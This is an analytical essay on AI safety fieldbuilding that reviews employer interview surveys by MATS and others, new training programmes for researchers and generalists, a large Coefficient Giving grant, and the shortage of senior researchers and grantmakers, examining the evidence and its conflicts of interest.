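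MATS says that its research managers "function as amplifiers", a term from its interview survey, but the survey did not cause it to create the role. MATS had already turned its Scholar Support team into a research management team for the winter 2023–24 cohort, before it published the interviews. Research managers meet most fellows and mentors weekly, help to plan projects and solve problems that hold them up. When MATS later considered adding more of them, it wanted them for career coaching and help with writing papers, needs it had seen among winter fellows who stayed on for the spring 2024 extension.

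MATS fellows estimated that research management helped them get 18% more done on average. Daniel Filan, a senior research manager, reasoned that a research manager with about six fellows therefore adds roughly as much as one extra fellow (6 × 18% = 108%). He thought it plausible, but not obvious, that the estimates could be taken at face value. Even if they can, one extra fellow is well below the value that a contributor to the 2024 report put on a manager, which was 2.5 to 5 employees. The contributor assumed that the organisation could not otherwise have hired the manager's team, whereas most MATS fellows would probably have taken part anyway.

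### Kidd's account in late 2025

About 18 months after the report, Haimes asked Kidd what the low-hanging fruit of AI safety fieldbuilding was, and Kidd answered Amplifiers, citing the 2024 interviews. The report had put Amplifiers first only for technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff, and its first conclusion for MATS's own programme was to favour Iterators. Kidd also described the interviewees more narrowly than MATS's own list did.

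Kidd's answer and the report can both be right. Employers may need more Iterators than Amplifiers, but a new programme may still do more good by training Amplifiers if many others already train Iterators. Kidd said that relatively few MATS alumni had taken Amplifier jobs and that the field had no good process for training people for them. The interviews measured demand, and he added his own judgement about which demand other programmes had neglected.

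Other parts of Kidd's account are harder to reconcile with the report. He said Amplifiers were almost as much in demand as Iterators at the larger companies, but in 2024 MATS had published only the order of the two types, which doesn't show how close they were. Kidd may have learned this from later conversations, but a listener would reasonably attribute it to the 31 interviews. MATS also wrote that year that targeted training for Amplifiers "might be unnecessary". By late 2025 Kidd was preparing an article on what such training might look like and trying to interest 80,000 Hours in the Amplifier type. If he succeeded, an idea from a 2024 employer survey could become career advice, as the votes for operations staff had in 2018.

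### A track for founders and a residency

MATS first offered a Founding and Field-Building track in its autumn 2026 cohort (*Autumn 2026*). The track is for founders, managers, and generalists who do a broad range of organisational work instead of specialising in research. According to MATS's *Founding and Field-Building*, important organisations increasingly lack management, there are more promising ideas than people to lead them, and money is arriving faster than the field can use it. One mentor is looking for applicants with something like early experience at a startup that grew successfully, five years at a top consultancy, or a record of running a fellowship.

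This goes further than MATS's 2024 promise not to select against Amplifiers. MATS doesn't mention the interviews among its reasons, but they probably had an indirect influence, since Kidd had been using them to argue that the field should train Amplifiers.

In August 2026 MATS (2026) opened applications for a residency of 6 to 24 months for up to 30 researchers a year. One of its three tracks is only for people founding a new research agenda or organisation, which is close to MATS's definition of a Connector. Otherwise the residency only loosely matches the 2024 conclusion, which was about giving Connectors time to develop, because applicants must already have a substantial body of work. It also accepts academics moving from neighbouring fields and MATS alumni who temporarily can't join one of the large AI companies. MATS justified the residency by saying that some safety problems need years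 of concentrated work, a reason that doesn't depend on what employers said.

### Programmes for people who don't do research

Before 2026, newcomers who wanted to organise, recruit or manage had few programmes to apply to. One was the Astra Fellowship, a five-month programme at the Berkeley research centre Constellation that set aside a few places for fieldbuilders. Constellation reports in *Astra Fellowship* that over 80% of the programme's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety, but the figure doesn't show how fieldbuilders fared.

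Pathfinder, run by Kairos, gives money and mentors to organisers of university AI safety groups. Kairos is a nonprofit that started in mid-2024 to bring more capable people into AI safety. It reported that within about a year the network had grown from a few dozen groups to nearly 100 and had received more than $1.4 million in grants. Most Pathfinder fellows still planned to become researchers. Kairos and Constellation estimated that Pathfinder and Astra together led to only five to ten fieldbuilding hires a year.

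Kairos and Constellation gave this estimate in April 2026, when they announced the Generator Residency, a three-month programme in Berkeley for generalists. They based their case on two years of running programmes, their own hiring, and about 30 conversations with senior leaders over the previous six months. The leaders consistently told them that research posts were not the hardest to fill. By their count, more than 20 research fellowships would produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, while about seven other fellowships would produce around 300.

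The imbalance between fellowships is weaker evidence of a shortage than it looks. Kairos and Constellation also estimated that a few hundred people do non-research work in AI safety, compared with a few thousand researchers, so non-research fellows make up roughly the same share of new fellows as non-research staff do of the field. Their account of job applications is more informative. Research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants, whereas other vacancies may attract hundreds of applications but only 0 to 5 from people who meet the core requirements. These figures come from their own experience and anecdotes, and they didn't say how many vacancies the figures cover.

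The core requirements were commitment to the mission, substantial knowledge of AI safety and general competence. Kairos and Constellation addressed why employers might find nobody suitable among hundreds of applicants. They distinguished "hard ops", such as finance and law, for which employers can hire experienced outsiders, from "soft ops", such as managing programmes or recruiting, where they thought knowledge of the field mattered more than professional experience. But they also wrote that motivated junior people can learn fairly quickly. If three months are enough, employers could hire some of the rejected applicants and teach them what they lack. Employers may have no manager with time to do this, or may prefer that a residency pay for the training, but neither reason would show that suitable people don't exist.

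Some of their other arguments didn't depend on employers. They thought that researchers outside the top 10% were adding less than before, and that AI might automate safety research sooner than most other work. They said that employers find generalists harder to hire than researchers, but did not claim that generalists matter more.

Generator's first cohort had 27 residents, according to Kairos and Constellation's *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*. Two were running a three-day workshop for experienced professionals considering a move into AI safety, and others were building a directory of candidates for several organisations or serving as chiefs of staff. The founders of Gen Stream, a smaller pilot in London, describe themselves as early-career generalists who "hit this exact gap". They want to reach people at an earlier stage than Generator does, and warn that a cohort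 may not run if too few suitable people apply.

### The $50 million grant

Later in 2026, Kairos (2026) announced a two-year, $50 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and described it as one of the funder's largest commitments to AI safety fieldbuilding. Kairos planned to expand Generator, run more workshops, start an incubator for new organisations, and build a shared database of programme participants and job applicants. It linked these plans to its argument in April that generalists were now the field's biggest talent gap. This is the clearest case of a large grant supporting a response to a reported talent need, although the account is Kairos's own and doesn't show how Coefficient Giving weighed the evidence.

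It is also unclear whether the finding led to the funding or the funding led to the finding. Kairos changed its strategy in February, two months before it published the argument, citing its new view of what the field lacked, more confidence in its own abilities, and the greater availability of funding. It thanked Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, and Asya Bergal in particular, for "substantially shaping the strategy". In April, Kairos and Constellation referred readers to Bergal for more on the need for people who are good at managing people and projects. MATS also names her as a source of project ideas for its new track. Bergal may well be right about what the field lacks, but agreement from organisations her employer funds is not independent evidence.

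Kairos also wrote that fieldbuilders had redirected much of their effort towards generalists since its April article, and gave MATS's new track as an example. The article is unlikely to have prompted the track, because MATS (2026) stopped taking applications on 7 June and would have had to design the track and find mentors within weeks. Kidd had also been making a similar argument since the previous year.

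Kairos had another reason for expanding its support for students. It now estimated that its best participants needed five to nine months before they did useful work, down from an earlier estimate of one to three years. The new estimate covers only the participants Kairos considered most promising, roughly the top 10% in its research programme and the top 30% in Pathfinder. People who progress quickly are more likely to look promising, so the estimate is weak evidence about a typical student.

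Funders have also influenced the surveys. In 2024 MATS named Open Philanthropy's calls for research proposals, alongside its own mentors' agendas, as examples of the established directions that funders preferred. In 2026 it listed Coefficient Giving's 2025 call for technical safety research as a source of ideas for its founders' track. Other funders are a limited check on this influence. Kidd said that some, such as Longview Philanthropy, look for good projects that Coefficient Giving hasn't funded, but find it very hard to identify any.

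### Surveying, training and fundraising for the same need

An organisation that asks employers what they lack, trains people accordingly, and raises money to train more may be doing its job well, but it can also go wrong without anyone noticing. A nursing school would be worse if it never spoke to hospitals, and there are few enough AI safety employers that a fellowship's staff can talk to most of them. Employers also test the training when they hire or reject its graduates. Coefficient Giving has a reason to want accurate answers too, since it funds many of the employers as well as the training, and would bear much of the cost of training people nobody needs.

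One objection is that few of the people involved gain from reporting that there is no shortage. MATS describes its mission as solving a "talent pipeline bottleneck", so a finding that employers mainly needed higher salaries, or already had enough applicants, would weaken the case for its budget. Applicants who spend a year preparing for jobs that don't open lose the most from a mistaken finding, and they have no part in the decision.

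Hiring is also an imperfect test, because the same funding can create the jobs. Suppose a programme reports that organisations can't find programme managers, and a funder pays it to train 30. A year later, 24 have jobs, and the programme reports an 80% placement rate. If 14 of them work for new training programmes that the funder has started since, only 10 filled the kind of post that prompted the grant.

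Part of the demand for generalists now comes from organisations that exist to recruit and train people for the field, such as Kairos. Kairos had three staff in January 2026, 12 by the time it announced the grant, and aimed for 18 by the end of the year. It advertised ten posts, five for heads of teams and none for researchers. The advertised salaries, $105,000 to $145,000 for generalists and up to $200,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area, are good evidence that Kairos wants these people. One commenter on the announcement worried that Kairos was taking on too many new directions at once and overestimating how clearly it could define success in each.

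Generator's organisers have at least set a target that can be checked. They hope to place most job-seeking residents in full-time roles at impactful organisations within 12 months of the programme's end, or by late August 2027 for the first cohort. If they also publish how many of those jobs are at training programmes and how many are at employers that share Generator's funder, readers will be able to judge how much of the demand existed before the grant.

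## Late 2025: MATS asks again, and the answers shift toward seniority

MATS interviewed employers again in the last quarter of 2025, before it opened its founders' track and Kairos turned its programmes towards generalists. John Teichman conducted all 23 interviews, analysed them and wrote the report. MATS chose the organisations based on its own knowledge of the field. They included AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety firms, think tanks, funders and government bodies. Most interviewees were founders, hiring managers, or leaders of teams and programmes, so as a group they were closer to hiring decisions than the mix of strategists, social scientists and employers MATS interviewed in 2024.

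Teichman mainly argues that AI safety organisations lack senior researchers who can supervise junior ones, and that this shortage explains how the field hires. He published his impressions but no counts, and warned that his observations on governance rest on a smaller sample because he held few interviews about it.

### How a shortage of supervisors shapes hiring

The argument is that a senior researcher has time to mentor only so many juniors well, even when there is money for new posts. An organisation that grows too quickly may overwhelm the seniors it already has.

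Employers therefore look for people who need little supervision. Suppose a research lead has five hours a week to supervise new hires. A beginner would need all five and do half as much useful work as an experienced researcher, who needs only one. The lead can take on one beginner or five experienced people, who together would do ten times as much work. If the organisation can afford the salaries, it does better to wait several months for experienced people than to hire the beginner now, even though the beginner would have been useful.

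A bad hire uses up the same scarce hours, so employers want to know in advance how somebody works without guidance. Interviewees most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, along with strong endorsements from colleagues whose judgement they knew. They considered both far more informative than credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references were of little use to them because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

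Fellowships provide the evidence that employers want. A fellow works under an established researcher for months, and the researcher can then tell employers about the fellow's independence, speed and research taste. In effect, this saves employers from having to run a long trial themselves.

This only partly relieves the shortage, because the mentors are themselves senior researchers, and supervising fellows leaves them less time for junior colleagues. The arrangement still saves time if several employers can use one mentor's judgement, or if the programme's research managers take over some of the supervision.

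Forum leaders and 80,000 Hours had already pointed to the burden of supervision in 2019. Teichman linked that burden to the importance of references and the growth of fellowships.

Ryan Kidd, who guided and edited the report, gave a similar account in January 2026 in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. Once an organisation is growing fast, he said, it mainly asks whether an applicant is good enough to justify the extra management. Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year. If the number of staff per supervisor stays the same, a team growing at that rate needs three times as many supervisors after a year, and at least two-thirds of them will be new to the role. The team therefore has a reason to assess almost every applicant as a possible manager.

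Kidd also mentioned that some people at OpenAI managed 10 to 20 others, and he believed one manager on the Anthropic team had 18. Both figures are well above the 5 to 10 Iterators per manager that a contributor to the 2024 report had assumed. Employers can evidently assign many people to one manager, but neither Kidd nor Teichman had measured how much worse the supervision becomes.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, an April 2026 review of published evidence on hiring, reports that research by BlueDot, which runs introductory AI safety courses, also found a need for senior researchers. This support is useful but not fully independent, since BlueDot trains newcomers too. The review also found that research managers are especially hard to recruit, and noted that a good one need not be a great researcher. If so, employers could relieve part of the shortage by hiring good managers, without waiting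 years for more senior scientists.

MATS did not discuss pay, although pay may explain some of the shortage at nonprofits. Kidd guessed that a junior software engineer joining one of the largest AI companies would earn around $350,000. He estimated that a research scientist at FAR AI, a safety nonprofit, would earn $100,000 to $170,000, though he thought that range might have risen.

### Jobs that the explanation does not cover

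Some larger, well-established organisations had supervisors with time to spare but couldn't grow because of internal rules on headcount, the number of posts that management allots to each team. MATS didn't say how many interviewees described this. A team leader in that position can accurately list the skills the team lacks but has no job to offer, however good the applicants are. An interviewer could identify these cases by asking, "If the right person applied tomorrow, could you hire them?"

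The largest AI companies also divide safety work into two kinds of job. Researchers test new ideas, while implementation staff build the successful ones into products. A change that makes a model refuse more harmful requests must not make it worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. According to MATS, nobody outside the companies can study this balancing work, and it requires senior software skills that usually take years in industry to develop.

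Companies mostly fill implementation jobs with their own engineers, who already know the internal systems. Fellows have a better chance at research jobs, particularly if they know how to evaluate language models or show strong commitment to the mission. An engineer who reads that AI companies "need safety engineers" should therefore ask which kind of job the company means, because outsiders may rarely get the implementation jobs.

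Governance employers most often lacked people with both policy knowledge and direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or what regulatory mechanisms are available. Clarke's interviewees had noticed similar gaps in junior researchers' knowledge in 2023. Teichman's interviewees also argued that many of the missing skills, such as judging political timing and building relationships with people in both parties, can't be learned by reading. They wanted candidates who could accept partial wins and persist through a frustrating process, and they valued internships and mentoring inside government for teaching these skills.

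The governance findings agree with the little other evidence available. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* mentions newer, unpublished data that also points to a need for experienced political operators and people who understand both technology and policy. It adds that some government posts require a particular citizenship, a security clearance, or a law or policy degree, none of which a fellowship can provide.

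### Senior engineers and AI tools

Some company teams said AI tools had "completely changed" their processes within three years. Teams were moving towards building whole features with AI agents, which are programs that can carry out a series of steps on their own. Interviewees found that senior engineers got much more out of these agents because they noticed when the generated code was badly designed and corrected the agent. Junior engineers often accepted the code as it was, and somebody later had to rewrite it.

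MATS concluded that automation may raise the standard people have to meet. This is plausible, although the interviewees were senior people judging their juniors. But Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the newest tools are so new that young people who use them constantly can be better at them than older colleagues who don't. He also said that some companies had started letting candidates use AI in coding interviews.

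### The two rounds compared

The three types of researcher from 2024 reappear in the new report.

| Type | Spring 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Iterators, who run and refine experiments | First choice of AI companies and small organisations; most organisations wanted more | Still strongly preferred for technical research |
| Connectors, who set new research agendas | Few organisations interested, except in people with strong records | Most technical organisations expected them to gain value within two years |
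| Amplifiers, who manage and coordinate | First choice of technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Demand growing, especially in governance and policy |

The preference for Iterators is the most reliable of these results, because it held across a change of interviewer, a different mix of organisations and 18 months of rapid change in AI. But employers seem to have become more demanding about experience. In 2024, small organisations wanted Iterators with some experience, "although not necessarily a lot", and yams and colleagues thought that even inexperienced Iterators could contribute strongly to a team with many experiments to run. By late 2025, employers typically wanted people who could work alone and contribute immediately. The large companies had asked for experienced Iterators in both rounds, so the shift matters most for beginners who hoped to start at a small organisation.

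The rise in Amplifier demand is harder to interpret because MATS had widened its scope to include governance. In the comments on the new report, its author wrote that many governance roles "broadly fit the Amplifier archetype", though he thought the match was imperfect. Suppose ten technical organisations each want one Amplifier in both years, and the second round adds five think tanks that each want someone to explain technical ideas to officials. Counting those people as Amplifiers would raise measured demand by half, even though no employer's needs had changed.

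Kidd's views may also have affected the emphasis. In November 2025, around the time of the interviews, he argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field drives away potential founders and Amplifiers by giving researchers too much status. He acknowledged a conflict of interest, since he helps to run an organisation that does fieldbuilding, and said his claims had less support than he would like. In the new report, MATS says that training people who set agendas may be worth more than training people to work on existing ones, but this is its own judgement about fieldbuilding rather than an answer from employers.

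The changed view of Connectors is more likely to be real. Interviewees' predictions differed in 2024, but a majority of the technical organisations agreed in 2025. They reasoned that choosing what to investigate matters more if AI takes over much of the daily work of running experiments, an argument that had become stronger since 2024. The definition of a Connector had changed slightly, though, from someone who linked theory to experiment to someone who created "entirely new research paradigms". Some of the people employers hope to hire in 2027 may be experienced Iterators with good judgement, whom MATS would not have called Connectors in the first round.

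A "majority" may also be only a few people. If 12 of the 23 interviews covered technical organisations and seven of those expected Connectors to gain value, the 95% confidence interval for all such organisations would run from 28% to 85%. The comparison would be much stronger if MATS had reported how many organisations took part in both rounds and how their answers changed. A team that wanted no Connectors in 2024 and two in 2025 would be better evidence of change than a difference between two separate groups of interviewees. The second round had one interviewer, so at least the same person applied the categories throughout.

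### Did the 2024 report hold up?

A reader on the EA Forum asked whether anyone had checked the accuracy of the 2024 report. The reader thought the new findings were believable but worried about people who train as Connectors or Amplifiers for jobs that never appear. The author replied that MATS hadn't specifically assessed this. He thought the three types remained sound but the emphasis was shifting. He said AI companies still wanted Iterators but expected AI to replace most of their skills within a few years, and were beginning to look for people who combine the Iterator and Connector types, or for Iterators with exceptional research taste. He judged the earlier predictions "directionally correct, but subject to change" and suggested checking again in two years.

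It is hard to say what direction the 2024 report predicted, because yams and colleagues said their priorities applied only at that moment. They expected nearly every organisation to benefit from Amplifiers as it grew, and MATS could have tested this by going back to the same employers and counting the managers they had hired since. It could also have asked how many Iterators these employers had found, out of those they wanted in 2024, and how long the search had taken. The second round shows that employers still asked for Iterators, but without such a check it doesn't show whether they had acted on the first request.

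### Forecasts that can be scored

The second report is easier to test because it gives dates. Kidd added his own forecast in January 2026, based on his expectations about AI progress.

| Forecast | Source | When to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Less demand for people in junior technical execution roles | Organisations in the late-2025 interviews | Late 2027 to late 2030 |
| Connectors become more valuable | Most technical organisations in those interviews | Late 2027 |
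| Amplifiers become the most wanted type | Kidd | January 2027 to January 2028 |

The second and third forecasts could both come true, since Connectors could gain value while Amplifiers overtook everyone, but they imply different advice. Kidd reasoned that AI will reduce the technical skill needed to contribute, so research will be limited by management and people skills. The employers expected AI to carry out the experiments, which would leave research limited by a shortage of good ideas. The published report contains the employers' version and not Kidd's, which suggests that its editor didn't simply impose his own view.

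The first forecast already has some evidence in its favour. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the junior share of Anthropic's technical hiring fell from 27% to 9%, though this covers the whole company and not only its safety teams. A falling share doesn't necessarily mean fewer jobs, because a company that tripled its technical hiring while the share fell from 27% to 9% would hire as many juniors as before. Anyone scoring the forecast should count both the share and the number of junior hires.

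Most evidence on AI doing research work comes from the same company, Anthropic, which rates its own model, Claude, on how much of the company's AI research and development it carries out. In the September result, Claude led 26 percent of that work, according to Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. None of the rated work was fully autonomous, according to the headline of EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026).

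METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, studied Anthropic from inside the company between August and October 2026. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3. METR attributed roughly 80% of the improvement to the use of AI in research and development. It found that researchers used AI mainly as an assistant, not a replacement, though it saw signs that autonomous contributions might soon matter more. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual.

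In informal polls, some Anthropic employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, shows how this could fit with a much smaller overall gain. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. A twelvefold gain on half the work makes the whole only about 1.8 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as ever. Anthropic had met this problem by June 2026. Claude was writing about 80% of the company's code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how human review of that code had become the constraint.

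Supervising AI was also taking more time. Business Today reports that setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10% of interactive sessions at Anthropic in autumn 2025 to 22% the following spring. The agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. This supports the interviewees' view that experienced judgement becomes scarcer as execution gets easier, and suggests that the shortage of supervisors Teichman described for junior staff also applies to AI systems.

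It is much weaker evidence about Connectors. A company whose work waits for code review needs people who can tell good output from bad, and an experienced Iterator can do that without having founded a research agenda. Some of the evidence fits Kidd's forecast better. Managers at Anthropic had doubled the number of changes they made to the company's code, so AI may already be making it easier for people with management skills to do technical work. Small safety nonprofits, which have less money and fewer engineers, may change more slowly.

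### Six recommendations and the length of a trial

MATS ended with six recommendations for training programmes, drawn from what employers had suggested:

- longer evaluation of candidates in realistic conditions before an employer hires them
- four-week work trials designed only to assess people
- a standard written evaluation of each fellow by their mentor
- practice on large, shared codebases like those at AI companies
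- placements inside real policy work, for example in congressional offices, think tanks or agencies
- broad teaching on AI safety strategy, including forecasting and the economics of computing power

The first two conflict, as MATS acknowledged by calling the shorter trials paradoxical. Some employers said that a three-month fellowship is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them screen four to five times as many candidates.

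A four-week trial may be enough to show whether someone can write good code and work well with a team. It is unlikely to show whether they can choose a worthwhile problem, or notice after six weeks that their approach is failing and find a better one. Employers had said this kind of independence was in short supply. Muehlhauser's team at Open Philanthropy had usually needed about two months to see who suited a research analyst job. Four-week trials therefore look better suited to Iterator jobs on established agendas than to jobs that require people to direct their own work.

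A programme could use both, with a four-week trial for many applicants and a longer placement for those who do well. This would give a chance to more people without a well-known referee, whom the current system serves worst. But supervising every trial would take a lot of senior staff time, and the trial would be hard for applicants who can't leave a job for a month without knowing whether they'll have another afterwards.

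The standard mentor evaluation would cost far less. MATS proposed that it cover research taste, execution speed, communication and independence. Its value depends on mentors being candid, but mentors who know that a fellow's next job depends on the form have a reason to be generous, as professors do when writing references. Asking mentors to compare their fellows would help, because they can't rank everyone first.

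## 2026: inquiries into operations, fieldbuilding, grantmaking and experienced newcomers

The MATS interviews of 2024 and late 2025 mostly concerned researchers. yams and colleagues put everyone who manages and coordinates into one type, the Amplifier, so an experienced recruiter or finance director could learn little from either round about who might hire them. Written evidence on other jobs was scarce. According to *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, fieldbuilders didn't write down their most important insights or kept them in unpublished documents that they shared at conferences.

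There were earlier signs of demand outside research. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 heads of AI safety organisations said they struggled most to find chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. 80,000 Hours reported this in a newsletter, without saying how many leaders named each.

### Generalists and personal connections

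In spring 2026, two professionals who were trying to move into AI safety asked employers in the field about generalists, meaning people who build organisations, run operations, or manage research and programmes. They approached about 20 organisations and heard from 12. By publication, they had held seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and received one written reply, so about seven people had contributed. All were senior staff, mostly in fieldbuilding and governance. The interviewers acknowledged that they had spoken to too few technical organisations.

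Four contributors said explicitly that employers usually found generalists through personal connections, such as a departing colleague's recommendation, and all but one of the others implied it. Open advertisements had often attracted few applicants, or applicants who knew too little about the field. AI tools had also made applying so easy that a well-written application no longer showed that a candidate was interested or could think clearly.

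Employers who recruit through acquaintances may not notice a shortage. The leader of one small research organisation said that operations hiring was not among its main problems, because a referral had solved its most recent hiring problem. The interviewers considered four possible explanations for the shortage: a lasting, field-wide lack of people; separate problems for employers, candidates and funders; local gaps that referrals fill; or a lack of people for certain jobs at certain stages of growth. They had too few interviews to choose between them.

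Several contributors thought the field had enough motivated juniors but too few people who had spent years managing staff or dealing with institutions elsewhere. If the contributors are right, programmes like the one Kairos and Constellation announced in April, to train junior generalists in three months, will mostly add to the already large group of juniors.

Most contributors said they wanted to hire from outside the field, but their organisations tended to hire from within it. Some researchers had become managers out of a sense of duty, and one contributor described having to correct the work of operations staff who had no operations background. Another joined a six-year-old organisation with no record of how it had made decisions, and had to contact former staff to reconstruct the history. Part of the apparent shortage of people may therefore be a lack of written procedures, since each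 new manager has to start again.

The interviewers disclosed that they had started with a solution in mind, a fellowship for specialised generalist jobs, and that this might have shaped how they gathered evidence. They also acknowledged that the gap might close without intervention.

### Experienced people trying to get in

The interviewers found many of the volunteers for their second study, published later in 2026, through the article. The study drew on 25 new interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety and seven with organisation leaders and people who recruit or train for the field. The professionals had worked for an average of 15 years in areas such as technology, law, government and communications. Thirteen people described the move as the most complicated career change they had made. That is a high share, but people who had moved easily would have had less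 reason to respond to an article about how hard the move was.

One senior professional applied for a job managing a small team and went through eight stages over eight months, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Others objected to work tests that required several days' travel. Seven could no longer justify continuing. Five had started their own projects, and three had won transition grants or paid fellowships.

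Employers also found hiring difficult. One received 670 applications for a special-projects post. Reading the CVs would take under six hours at 30 seconds each, the low end of the reading times the interviewers heard about, and about 56 hours at five minutes each. Some applicants had tailored their CVs so closely to the advertisement that they couldn't discuss their listed experience on a call. One organisation found that people with impressive operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials, while a candidate with a less obvious background did very well.

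Another hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who looked ready to advance, whereas Kairos and Constellation had put the usual number at 0 to 5. Both accounts could be accurate, because Kairos and Constellation required knowledge of AI safety, which a candidate can lack and still look excellent on paper. The number of qualified applicants depends heavily on whether an employer requires that knowledge from the start.

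The interviewers also estimated how much time applicants spend. If 500 people each spend four hours applying for a job, they spend 2,000 hours in total, and only one of them is hired. Even if 90% of the applications took almost no effort because AI wrote them, the remaining 50 people would spend 200 hours. A technology professional described a practice at large technology companies of making an offer to the first candidate who met every criterion. This would save time for both sides, but employers would have to know their criteria in advance. Five people on the hiring side described questions that tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended, more than professional competence.

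One commenter on *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026) called her own path "remarkably similar", and another wanted opportunities that, unlike the Generator Residency in Berkeley, didn't require people to relocate for months.

### Experience without context, or context without experience

Employers repeatedly described having to choose between people who cared about AI risk and knew the field but had little professional experience, and seasoned managers who knew almost nothing about it. The April 2026 review of published evidence, which also included interviews with five senior operations professionals, reported this choice for heads of operations, chiefs of staff and grantmakers.

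Several contributors to the spring study thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most generalist jobs in weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years to develop. In at least one case, a senior person with no AI safety background picked up the context in weeks and greatly improved the organisation's efficiency. Several of the organisation heads surveyed by 80,000 Hours also said that a short course or fellowship could give enough background for jobs outside technical research, even to someone with only one to three years of relevant experience.

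A commenter who had run an AI safety group in Australia and New Zealand doubted that weeks were enough without extensive individual mentoring. He thought an accountant could do well without understanding the field's strategy, but anyone else hired without that understanding would be hard to promote, and another organisation might later put them in a job that didn't suit them. The reviewer, who had trained as a fieldbuilder, partly agreed, arguing that even junior fieldbuilders need a broad network and a working knowledge of strategy that reading groups can't provide. The disagreement is smaller than it looks if a finance director needs weeks and a fieldbuilder needs months. But a fieldbuilder's mentoring has to come from experienced people, who were already short of time to supervise researchers.

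For *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, BlueDot spoke to more than ten hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications. Their main difficulty was finding people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about the risks. Few people had five years in the field, so employers accepted a strong record elsewhere combined with serious engagement with AI safety. Most of these organisations had fewer than 50 staff and couldn't match technology companies' salaries, so asking for commitment is partly a way to find people who will accept less pay.

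BlueDot concluded that the biggest barrier for capable people was context, and recommended its own free 30-hour course. BlueDot benefits from this conclusion, but respondents to the 2025 survey also mentioned its courses more often than any other programme. A course can't give people the record of leading projects that the same hiring managers said was missing.

### Does the field know which jobs it is filling?

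One commenter on the spring study thought the interviewers were asking the wrong people. The commenter described AI safety as a field still in its infancy, whose organisations preferred insiders, took little interest in how established industries staff their research teams, and couldn't define their own needs, so they specified jobs badly and chose poor tests. The commenter saw calling every non-technical job "generalist" as a symptom, because recruiting, finance and programme management are each specialisms, and suggested that studying how much organisations spend on each kind of role might reveal more than asking leaders what troubled them.

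The second study supports much of this. Five of the people from outside the field described advertisements that seemed to combine an organisation's unresolved problems into one job, and four found job titles with no equivalent in their own industries. An employer who wants one person to run events, manage grants, write the newsletter and advise the director on strategy may truthfully report that nobody suitable applied. Splitting the job in two might fill it faster than any fellowship would, although a small organisation may not be able to afford two salaries.

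A public health professional with more than 20 years' experience wrote that several people had told her former government employees were too rigid for AI safety. She replied that public health staff constantly make decisions on new problems with too little information. A commenter who had worked in financial services thought that employers without recruiting expertise feared bad hires and so favoured people they already knew. The commenter wrote that financial services companies accepted occasional bad hires as normal and worried more about leaving posts empty.

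The spring interviewers accepted that "generalist" was only shorthand and agreed that they should look at mature fields. After the second round, they asked whether AI safety could learn anything from the former US Presidential Management Fellowship. Graduates in any subject took one national assessment of writing, analysis and communication, and those who passed could take a two-year paid placement in any federal agency. AI safety has no single employer, but several organisations could agree to accept one test.

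### Thirty to sixty grantmakers

Grantmakers may be the scarcest group by headcount. In March 2026 a grantmaker who had just left Coefficient Giving estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigated and recommended AI safety grants. Including programme leaders and people in related jobs raised the estimate to perhaps 70 to 90. The grantmaker spent about 20 minutes on these figures and reported low confidence in them. The April reviewer repeated the lower range without that caveat.

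Funding has grown much faster than this group could have. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, donors gave around $9 million to AI safety in 2017, while Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million in 2025 and planned to spend over $1 billion in 2026. Dividing $1 billion by 30 to 60 people gives $17 million to $33 million each, and the figure at Coefficient Giving must be higher because it employs only some of them.

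In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) wrote that Coefficient Giving's hiring rounds routinely ended with fewer hires than planned, and that it had just extended a deadline because too few people had applied. When a strong candidate declined, it usually hired nobody rather than a slightly weaker runner-up. He expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year. Without that person, he wrote, the money would usually be granted a year later, so the loss comes only from the delay. At the 16% annual discount rate that leaders gave for donations in 2018, delaying $30 million by a year costs about $4 million. Funders who expect AI to transform the world within a few years would put the cost much higher.

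Scott Alexander, a writer who has sometimes made grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, asked why so many bright applicants weren't enough. The former Coefficient Giving grantmaker had told him that the job needed relatively senior people, perhaps with six or more years of experience. If so, he wrote, employers should state this in their advertisements, because otherwise thousands of people would work on applications that had no chance. This was why he had stopped urging his friends to apply.

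Muehlhauser didn't fully agree with that requirement. He named four people his team had hired during or soon after their studies who had moved large sums within 18 months. A reader pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. Muehlhauser added that his team could take on only a limited number of beginners before it needed more managers with experience.

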